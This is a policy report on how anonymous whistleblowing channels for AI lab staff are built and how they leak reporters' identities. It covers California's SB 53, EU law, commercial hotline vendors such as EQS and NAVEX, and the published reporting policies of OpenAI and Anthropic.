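# Designing anonymous channels for AI lab staff to report safety violations

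## What an anonymous reporting channel must do

An anonymous reporting channel lets people report wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation without the recipient learning who they are. Interest in such channels has grown at the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff at these companies see how models are tested before release, which outsiders see little of, and the models used only internally, which outsiders see even less of.

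Much of what staff might report concerns their company's safety framework, which is its published set of rules for testing its models and limiting severe risks from them. A framework typically lists the dangers that worry the company, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It also sets out which tests the company will run and which safeguards it will add if a model does too well on them.

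Suppose an engineer works on a six-person team that runs the biological tests. The framework requires the full set of tests on the model version the company will release. A week before launch, the engineer finds that the team ran them only on an earlier version, but the launch record lists them as complete. The manager who signed the record also writes the engineer's performance reviews.

The engineer is fictional, but real insiders have described a similar situation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has collected press accounts based on unnamed staff. In one from April 2025, OpenAI insiders said that the company had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released.

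The conduct the engineer has seen may be legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a nearly identical example, a company releasing a model without following its own safety protocol, as conduct that may be risky and against company policy yet legal. Most American whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal acts. AIWI's 2025 post *Call on AI Companies* argued that someone who reports a breach of a safety framework is protected only if the company's whistleblowing policy covers such reports in a way that employees can enforce in court. California's SB 53, which passed later that year, now protects some AI staff who report severe risks. The frameworks don't provide the missing protection either. In its framework, OpenAI invites any employee to report violations and promises to investigate, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found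 no guarantee in it of anonymity or freedom from retaliation.

Anonymity can protect an engineer who can rely on neither the law nor the employer's promise, because a company cannot knowingly punish a reporter it cannot identify. A manager who guesses may still punish the wrong person.

### Anonymous, confidential and pseudonymous reports

An anonymous report is one whose recipient does not know, and has no record of, who sent it, and so cannot reveal the sender's name. With a confidential report, the recipient knows the name and promises to restrict who else learns it. Even a sincere promise can fail, because a court can order the recipient to break it or a colleague can forward the wrong email.

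Because the definition above says "has no record of", it excludes some reports that arrive without a name. If the engineer uses a web form and the server logs every visitor's network address, the compliance officer who opens the report sees no name, but the lab has a log it could use to identify the engineer.

A pseudonymous reporter withholds their name but keeps a fixed label, such as a case number or an alias. The recipient can then tell that two messages come from the same person, and can write back. A pseudonymous report can also be anonymous, and a channel needs some such label to allow any conversation with an unnamed reporter. However, the recipient can combine details from messages under the same label to narrow down who the reporter is. One message might reveal that the sender works on testing, and a later one that they were away in March.

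### From writing to reply

The engineer writes the report, deciding how much to include, and sends it by phone, web form or special software. The recipient may be an outside firm, a company lawyer, a board member or a regulator. They check whether the report is plausible and whether the sender is likely to be an insider. If it passes, an investigator pulls the test logs and talks to the team. Finally, the engineer receives a reply, which may be an account of what the company did about the problem or a question, such as which version of the model the engineer meant.

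Identity can leak at three places along this path: in the sending, in the content, and in what the recipient does next.

Metadata can reveal who sent a report. It is information about a message other than its content, such as the time it was sent, the device and network address it came from, and the author's name stored in an attached file. Encryption hides the words of the report but does not, by itself, hide the fact that a particular laptop contacted a reporting site at 11:40 on a Tuesday night.

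A report's content can identify the engineer because few people know what the engineer knows. The anonymity set is the group of people who could have sent the report, given what an observer knows. If the engineer writes only that the company is cutting corners on testing, the set may include hundreds of staff. If the report gives the version number and the date of the test run, the set shrinks to six people, or five without the manager who signed the record. Software can't prevent this, because the recipient has to be able to read the report, and an investigator needs the version number and date to check the claim.

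Even when a report arrives safely, the recipient's handling of it can expose the engineer who sent it. A compliance officer might forward the engineer's text word for word to the head of the department. An investigator might ask for a log file that only one person had reason to look at, or call in the six team members the morning after the report arrives. A reply can also expose the engineer if they read it on a work computer.

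### Who might try to identify the reporter

The people with a motive or an opportunity to unmask the engineer have quite different views of the same events.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's manager | Who knew about the earlier version, who has already complained, how each team member writes | Device and network logs |
| The company's security team | Traffic from company devices, records of who opened which file, internal chat and email | The report itself, unless someone forwards it |
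| The operator of an outside hotline | The full text, the time, and the phone number or network address unless the system discards it | Knowledge of who works on what |
| An outside observer, such as an internet provider or a reader of a published report | That a device contacted a reporting site, or the published wording | The company's files and staff |

The entry about earlier complaints is easy to underrate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs a large reward programme for whistleblowers. According to SEC figures cited on AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies*, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisations. If the engineer has already objected in a team meeting, the manager will suspect them from the first paragraph of the report.

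Each of these views is partial, but combining them could identify the reporter. If a hotline operator passes the full text of a report to the company, the recipients can consult both the manager and the security team, so it matters who receives it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in late 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company against the complaint. OpenAI has since updated its policy, according to The Information.

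Security teams have also become better at identifying sources from content alone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security staff feed the text of news stories about the company into a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system picks out files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The account rests on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anybody this way. But the method would work just as well on the text of an internal report, even if the sender's network address were perfectly hidden.

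### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It followed a public dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to promise never to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, had risked nearly $2 million by refusing. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

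In the second of the letter's four principles, the signatories ask companies to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In return, they accept in the fourth principle that once an adequate process exists, staff should use it before making confidential information public. Until then, staff should remain free to go public.

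In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who signed the letter, explains the principles with examples from an imaginary company, AICorp. In his good example, an employee's anonymous report goes at the same time to every board member, to someone at a regulator if the matter falls within its remit, and to a technically trained person at a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. In his bad example, AICorp's whistleblower phone line leads to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can keep an embarrassing concern quiet. He also describes an employee misusing the channel by filling in the form with trade secrets unrelated to any risk, hoping that they will leak.

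Simultaneous delivery prevents any single director from burying the engineer's report, because the whole board, a regulator and an outside expert all have it. Saunders adds that the independent body should have enough standing to say publicly that it has received several concerns about a company, without giving details. But sending the report to more people doesn't fix the phone line's other fault, which is that reports can be traced. If anything, it makes tracing easier, because each additional recipient could forward the text or ask a clumsy question.

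Neither the signatories nor Saunders explains what would make the process "verifiably" anonymous. The letter uses the word once. Saunders repeats it when he quotes the principle, but after that asks only that reports be anonymous. He comes closest to defining it in his preamble, where he wants concerns handled in a way that does not depend on trusting the company, and calls trust "a poor way to relate to any corporation". A natural reading is that employees should be able to check the anonymity for themselves, but in his good example an AICorp employee could not tell whether the form recorded their network address. The word could also mean that the recipient can confirm an unnamed sender is on staff, which is a different problem with its own cryptographic tools. Saunders concedes that the principles are not fully precise.

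### Whether staff want anonymity

There is little direct evidence on how many AI staff would report only anonymously, but more on whether they trust their existing channels. One insider told AIWI that they knew little about their company's whistleblowing procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, an employee at that company could attract notice just by taking the training, before reporting anything.

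In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with AIWI founder Karl Koch, host Nathan Labenz cited the group's earlier survey of staff at leading AI developers. Most respondents did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. About half doubted their ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious concern, and none was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it effectively. The respondents were willing to talk to a whistleblower support group, so they may well be more worried than their colleagues. More staff may also know about their company's policy now that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken steps on theirs.

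AIWI has been running a further survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six developers, and has promised a report. No results appear to be out as of early December 2026, but the survey's organisers face the same problems as any anonymous channel. AIWI advises respondents to use a personal device and a private network. To screen out impostors, it includes questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. Near the top of the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection", but further down it describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may be compatible if the promise covers only things like network addresses, but a wary respondent has to take that on trust.

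Recent dismissals have given staff more reason to be wary. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said that they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three said they feared that staff would become less willing to disagree openly about safety. In January OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, and they also disagree about the reason. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation in such a case is nearly impossible to prove, and that this is itself a warning to remaining staff.

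However, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that only four of 30 whistleblowers (13%) had sought anonymity, in cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. That looks low for a group in which 57% to 67% suffered retaliation, depending on how one counts the unclear cases.

Beri and Baker put little weight on the 13%. They drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. Anonymous reporters are less likely to appear on such lists because a named person makes a better news story. The sample also includes only people whose reports reached the public, so it would miss an engineer whose anonymous message led a company to quietly rerun its tests. Beri and Baker suspect that distress played a part too, since people under severe stress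 may not think carefully about protecting themselves. Some whistleblowers also have good reasons to give their names. For example, retaliation against a publicly known critic is easier to spot.

The four who did seek anonymity all went to journalists or publishers, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often anonymous whistleblowers are exposed. Beri and Baker still recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.

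AIWI's own case collection has a very different ratio, with six named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies, whose cases began between 2018 and 2024, and sixteen anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far more common than named reporting. The comparison is loose, because AIWI chose the cases from a pool of more than 70 and the two sets cover different periods. All sixteen disclosures reached the public through journalists, who normally know who their sources are, so many were probably confidential reports in the sense defined above.

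## What the law requires of anonymous channels at AI developers

Since January 1, 2026, California has required some AI developers to give staff an anonymous way to report problems internally. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes this requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Most of the act deals with documents that developers must publish or send to the state. Its last part adds whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code.

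The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also requires the largest developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the act binds the company in the earlier example, the engineer who reports that the team skipped a required test is reporting a breach of state law.

### The duty in section 1107.1

Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code requires a "large frontier developer" to provide "a reasonable internal process" for covered employees to make anonymous disclosures. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk.

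To use the process, an employee must believe in good faith that their information points to either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. For the second ground, the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. A violation is a much easier ground for the engineer, who can compare the test logs with the framework without estimating casualties.

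The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It therefore needs a way to reply to an anonymous reporter, which a one-way phone line or a suggestion box would not provide. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person.

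LawAI values the quarterly rule because it lets the board monitor the channel itself. The rule also meets part of what the signatories of the Right to Warn letter wanted. But directors might not see a report until three months after it arrives. If the launch is a week away, the company could release the engineer's model before it had to update anyone.

### Which developers must provide a channel

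The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. On January 26, 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large.

LawAI could count only what was public, and companies seldom publish how much computation they use. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

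Anthropic may still be covered. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if the company hasn't released it, and "most" leaves room for several. The act also counts compute used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports a clarification from Anthropic that its figures include this later training. Another user replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, though that is an outsider's guess.

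METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that SB 53 and three similar laws govern, but does not specify which law applies to which company. Anthropic (2026) proposed broader coverage in its June 2026 policy framework. Its rules would apply to developers of models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if those developers also exceed a revenue or research-spending limit.

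Because of this uncertainty, staff may not know whether they have a legal right to their company's channel or whether the company could withdraw it. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the act covers. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the act into practice, still listed the choice of companies among the open design questions.

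### Who may use it

The engineer runs biological tests and is very likely a covered employee. Coverage is less clear for a colleague who trains models or guards the company's servers. LawAI notes that on a broad reading, the term could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since critical safety incidents include certain thefts of a model. On a narrow reading, it could mean only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading applies. Late amendments to the bill narrowed who was eligible, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

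The act does not cover contractors or the staff of outside firms that evaluate models. LawAI considers this a serious limitation because developers often hire contractors for safety testing.

Employees who are not covered can rely on an older law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any California employee who reports a violation of law to the government or to someone in the company with authority to investigate it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. LawAI reasons that anyone who used the anonymous channel to report a violation would have this protection, since the channel must lead to people who can investigate. However, the act does not require a company to open the channel to everyone. If a company admits only covered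 employees, there are also fewer people who could have sent any given report, which makes the sender easier to identify.

The act requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights. A developer can either post a notice in every workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send written notice each year and make sure that every covered employee acknowledges it. Unlike posting a notice, sending individual notices requires the developer to draw up a list of covered employees, who are also the people most likely to have sent an anonymous report.

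### SB 53 as a design specification

The act contains very little guidance on how to keep reporters anonymous. It does not define "anonymously", so it is unclear, for example, whether a web form that logs network addresses would comply.

The act also does not define "reasonable". LawAI worries about a channel run by the company's in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive whom a report might accuse. The section does not rule out either arrangement. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* (2026), guidance from a California legal publisher, sensibly advises that channels should be accessible, confidential and monitored by trained staff, but the section does not mention confidentiality or training.

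The most serious omission is that the act does not expressly bar a company from trying to find out who sent a report. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify the sender. An employee could argue that the search is itself retaliation, which the act prohibits, but the act leaves that term undefined too.

Even the quarterly rule can work against the reporter. The company must share "the disclosures and responses", but the act does not specify whether a summary is enough or whether directors should see the original text. The exception for an accused officer removes the company's duty to share the report with that person but does not forbid sharing it. The exception applies only if the reporter has alleged wrongdoing by the officer, so an officer the reporter did not think to accuse would still receive the report. It also does not mention managers below officer rank, such as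 the one who signed the engineer's launch record.

Enforcement is also weak. The penalty of up to $1 million applies to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, but not to a missing or leaky reporting channel. LawAI puts the state's fine for breaking the whistleblower rules at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A company could voluntarily increase its potential liability by writing specific guarantees into its framework, such as a promise that the channel will keep no network logs. Breaking that promise would arguably breach the framework and carry the larger penalty.

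### Good faith and reasonable cause

The act sets a stricter standard for protection from retaliation than for access to the channel. An employee needs only good faith, meaning an honest belief, to use the channel. Section 1107.1(a) protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has violated the act or poses a catastrophic danger. An honest belief is not enough if the facts available to the employee would not have led a reasonable person to share it.

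Suppose the engineer looks in the team's shared folder, finds no results for the final version of the model, and reports that nobody ran the tests. But another team had run them and filed the results in the launch record, which the engineer could have opened. The engineer was honest and entitled to use the channel. If the company then identifies and fires the engineer, it can argue that a reasonable person would have checked the record first. If a court agrees, the engineer has no claim under the section, as LawAI points out.

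LawAI considers reasonable cause a fairly generous standard, so the gap should affect people who have seen only part of the evidence rather than an engineer who has the test logs. There may be many such people, since many respondents in AIWI's survey doubted their own judgement of such concerns.

An employee who meets the standard has advantages in court. They need to show only that their report more likely than not contributed to their punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case proceeds and, if the employee wins, can make the company pay their legal fees. But an anonymous reporter has to come forward to use any of these advantages. They must also persuade the court that the company knew or suspected who they were, which is harder the better the channel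 hid their identity.

### Reporting to the state instead

A covered employee can bypass the company and report to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI criticises these outside routes because the law does not require them to be anonymous or confidential. That is slightly too harsh on the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, because section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. But this requirement covers only that review, and it does not stop the state from knowing who called.

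SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports that omits anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. However, officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the law doesn't require them to consider the risk of exposing the reporter.

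An outside recipient also has to understand the report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reported that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert, and urged the state to build anonymous, secure channels as well.

### Supporters and critics

Before the bill passed, Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* presented the anonymous channel as an additional line of defence. LawAI adds that a company can fix a problem sooner if staff feel safe raising it internally. Ziosi and colleagues defend the act as a whole as a source of evidence, because companies disclose how they manage risks, the state checks their claims, and later laws can build on what the state learns.

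Critics mostly accept that a channel is worth having. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with recognising that staff need a secure channel, but finds the protections around it inadequate. Winshell calls the protections an illusion.

A poorly built channel may be worse than none if it persuades an engineer to write down details they would otherwise have taken to a lawyer. SB 53's minimum requirements would allow such a channel, and there is little sign of pressure to raise them. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act in August 2026, but the changes described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) concerned security and the monitoring of models still in training.

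### European Union

EU law is weaker than California's on requiring companies to accept anonymous reports, but much stricter about what they may do with a reporter's identity. The main EU law is the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through their own laws.

| | SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company accept anonymous reports? | Yes, from covered employees of large frontier developers | Each member state decides |
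| Who inside the company may learn the reporter's identity? | No rule | Only the staff authorised to handle reports, unless the reporter consents or a legal exception applies |
| What must a reporter have believed to be protected from retaliation? | Had reasonable cause to believe there was a violation or catastrophic danger | Had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true |
| When must the company report back? | Every month | Within three months of acknowledging the report |

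The directive's confidentiality rule covers any information that could directly or indirectly reveal the reporter's identity. In the engineer's case, that could include the version number and the date of the test run. People who report anonymously and are later identified keep their protection from retaliation if they meet the directive's other conditions.

The EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports about breaches of the Act, starting August 2, 2026. That date appears to have held, since METR mentioned no delay when it updated its comparison of AI laws five days beforehand. METR wrote that employees with contracts under EU law "will have enforceable protections against retaliation". The EU's AI Office also runs an online reporting tool. These measures offer little help to an engineer employed in San Francisco under a Californian contract.

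### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, probably adds no anonymous channel. METR's summary table lists its obligations as the same as California's, apart from a more detailed framework and faster incident reports, which implies that RAISE protects whistleblowers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), singles out RAISE as a law without such protections. The CSIS paper is the better guide on this point because it compares the laws provision by provision, while METR does not discuss RAISE separately. New York staff can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which LawAI describes as broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers that break no law.

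The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would ban retaliation against AI staff who report dangers, but would not require companies to offer an anonymous channel. The Trump administration's priority has been to limit state regulation. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would override those laws. Executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

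SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode state AI laws without requiring a reporting channel, it could remove the only explicit duty in American law for developers to let staff report these dangers anonymously.

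## Third-party hotlines and secure inboxes

Anonymous reporting lines are much older than SB 53. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required companies listed on American stock exchanges to let employees report accounting problems anonymously, and many companies pay an outside firm to run the line. AI developers now buy from the same firms, including the American company NAVEX and the Munich software company EQS, which has more than 14,000 client organisations according to its *Whistleblowing Software for Secure Reporting and Case Management*.

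A third-party hotline lets staff report safety violations to people who have no stake in a launch and don't know anyone on the team. But the lab chooses and pays the operator, and receives the reports.

### Following a report through a hotline

When an engineer opens a hotline's web page, the operator's server must receive the network address of the engineer's device to send the page back. Operators differ in whether they keep the address. EQS states that it logs no addresses, collects no metadata and does not fingerprint devices (recognise them by details such as screen size and fonts). The engineer can use the browser's built-in tools to see what the page loads, but cannot see what the server stores.

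When staff visit a hotline's site on a work laptop or the office network, the company gets its own record, usually including the site's name and the time. Operators often give each client a separate web address, so the name alone can show that somebody visited the company's hotline. Monitoring software on the laptop can also record the screen or keystrokes before the browser encrypts anything. If staff reach the form through a company login, the login system also records who they are.

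Calling the hotline can reveal an engineer's phone number and voice. The operator's phone system normally receives the caller's number, and on American toll-free lines it can do so even when the caller has blocked caller ID. A call from a work phone also leaves an entry in the company's call records. EQS sells both automated and call-centre phone intake. A call-centre agent can type up the conversation so that nobody at the company hears it. With an automated line, a case handler who has met the engineer might recognise their voice in the recording. EQS offers AI transcription, but that conceals the engineer's voice only if the company cannot play the original recording.

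The form or the agent then asks what happened, when, who was involved, and whether the reporter wants updates. Requesting updates can expose the reporter's identity despite all the earlier precautions. EVG, an Austrian maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, offers email updates through its web form and warns that anyone who gives an address voluntarily gives up their anonymity.

Some operators try to remove identifying details before a case handler sees the report. EQS offers AI tools that strip out personal data, translate from more than 80 languages and write summaries. Each client chooses which tools to switch on, and the engineer may not know which ones are in use. The tools need readable text, so encryption can't hide the report from the platform at that point. The details that would expose the engineer are also not personal data in the usual sense. A tool that removes names and phone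 numbers would probably leave in the version number and the date of the test run, because the software and any outside agent lack the context that only six people had both.

Attachments are riskier still because they contain metadata, and a screenshot of a test log may show a username. EQS lists a "File Detox" feature for uploads, but its product page does not explain what the feature removes. Cleaning a file also cannot protect the reporter if company records show that only one person exported it.

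When the engineer submits the report, the site displays a case number and a password for the secure inbox. The operator has no other way to contact the engineer, so losing the password usually ends the conversation.

The platform then delivers the report to the company. EQS's software can sort reports automatically by six attributes that the client sets. According to EQS's *Security*, case handlers see only the countries and categories assigned to them, and a client can require two people to approve critical functions. The handler who gets the case sees the text, any attachments and the time the report arrived. The software also timestamps every later action, which helps a company show a regulator that it took the report seriously. However, the arrival time can also help the company identify the engineer without the operator's records, for example if the report arrived at 11:52 p.m. and the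 network log shows one laptop on the hotline's site from 11:40.

A few days later the engineer logs in to the inbox and finds a question from the handler. Every login creates the same risks as the first visit, and many reporters never log in again. In a case study of Gategroup, an airline caterer with 41,000 employees, EQS reports that users of the company's earlier system often didn't check back because the login was cumbersome, and that recorded phone messages were frequently inaudible. EQS was advertising its own replacement for that system, so it had reason to stress the faults, but some reporters will fail to check any inbox that doesn't notify them. Anonymous reporters will see the monthly updates that SB 53 requires only if they log in again.

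### What the reporter has to trust

An operator that discards network addresses cannot hand over old ones to its client or a court, but the engineer cannot easily tell whether the operator discards them. The company's contract with the operator governs what the operator keeps and what the company may ask for. The engineer is not a party to that contract and will probably never see it.

Outside audits help somewhat. PwC audits EQS every year under a standard that tests whether a firm's controls worked over a period of time. An auditor with access to the servers may be able to verify the privacy protections that EQS calls "independently verifiable", but an engineer with only a browser can't. An engineer who doesn't want to rely on the operator can hide their network address with software such as Tor, but the operator can still read the report.

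I would expect commercial pressure to show up in small choices rather than in outright betrayal.

The company is the client, so it decides how long to keep recordings, whether to pay for the anonymisation tools, and who receives which cases.

That last setting matters most when the person receiving a report is also accused in it. EQS advertises that its software escalates senior issues immediately to "appropriate leadership", which is the wrong place to send a report about that leadership. EVG sensibly asks on its form whether top management is involved, so that the company can route the report around them. But reporters can only flag people they know to be involved, and the engineer may not know that the head of compliance approved skipping the test.

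### What the AI companies offer

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their anonymous channels. OpenAI (2026) describes its Integrity Line in a policy dated January 12. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, contains a commitment on reporting breaches of the framework, most recently in the July 8, 2026 version. A separate Anthropic policy sets out the procedure. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) identifies NAVEX as the supplier of Anthropic's channel.

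| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the channel covers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the safety framework; other policies cover other misconduct |
| Who supplies the software | EQS, judging by the web address | NAVEX |
| Who receives reports | The Compliance team | The officer responsible for the framework, or another recipient the reporter chooses, including an executive who does not report to that officer |
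| What happens if a recipient is accused | The company checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct case | If the report concerns the responsible officer, at least one recipient is a board member |
| Can the company reply to an anonymous reporter? | Yes | Yes, through NAVEX's inbox |
| Is there a ban on trying to identify the reporter? | No express ban | None in the framework's reporting commitment |

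OpenAI could handle the engineer's report in either of two ways. It treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which leads to an investigation with interviews and document searches. The company aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. But it also lists noncompliance with its safety framework as an "AI Safety Concern", which gets only a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If a senior executive knowingly approved skipping the test, the review could end there. OpenAI promises to message the engineer when the review ends, but doesn't mention the monthly updates in SB 53.

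The review could also reveal the engineer's identity. Compliance conducts it with "relevant subject matter experts", and at many companies the main experts on biological testing would be the six people on the engineer's team. On the misconduct track, the lead investigators may come from Security, which reportedly uses ChatGPT to trace leaks.

OpenAI tells staff who use the hotline anonymously that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". This promise is useful, but it covers the hotline's metadata, not the logs on a work laptop. The policy links to the hotline through both a public address and a shortcut of the kind that usually works only on a company's internal network, so a careful reporter would type in the public address on a personal device. Someone could still work out who sent a report from its text. For staff in the EU, OpenAI adds that it will not pass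 on information from which someone could deduce a reporter's identity, except to authorised staff, with consent, or where the law requires it.

Anthropic gives people more control over who reads their reports. According to AIWI, in December 2025 reports went to the responsible officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan, and reports about him went to the company's president. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an expanded policy with more channels and a way to ask informally about possible breaches. The rule that reports about the officer must go to a board member is an improvement, but the recipient could still be part of management because executives also sit on the board. Anthropic also promises to update the board quarterly on all reports, including those it could not substantiate.

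Much less is public about the channels at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. As of November 2025, none of them had published a whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. All three may have changed their internal rules since SB 53 took effect.

- **Google DeepMind:** Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and prohibits retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. The institute's summary does not name an operator or mention a rule against identifying reporters.
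- **Meta:** The code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that the institute could not find. Meta does link to a reporting line, and its address points to EQS as the supplier.
- **xAI:** The company has stated that staff have protections for raising "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. It described its internal channel to the institute but has not published a policy.

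Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework directs employees to the company's existing reporting channels and promises them protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity, but leaves the details to those channels.

Some companies' private answers are more reassuring than their public documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes survey answers stating that the whistleblowing function can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. But an employee deciding whether to report cannot hold a company to a survey answer. An express ban on trying to identify reporters would be easy for these companies to adopt, and it would give an exposed reporter a specific rule to cite.

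### The EU AI Office's tool

The engineer could also go to a regulator. On November 24, 2025, the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, launched an anonymous reporting tool. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so its praise is not entirely independent.

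The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of certain AI systems that the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. This is much broader than SB 53's covered employees. People outside the EU can also use the tool, including an engineer in San Francisco, although EU protection from retaliation would not apply there. The engineer's safety report would probably be within scope, because the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

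The channel works much like a company hotline. The reporter writes in any official EU language, attaches documents and gets a secure inbox. The European Commission says reporters can use the inbox to follow progress and answer questions while staying anonymous. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen working days whether it has the authority to handle the case. It reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines suit an investigation better than an emergency, such as a launch a week away.

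AIWI says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and must get the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI adds that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

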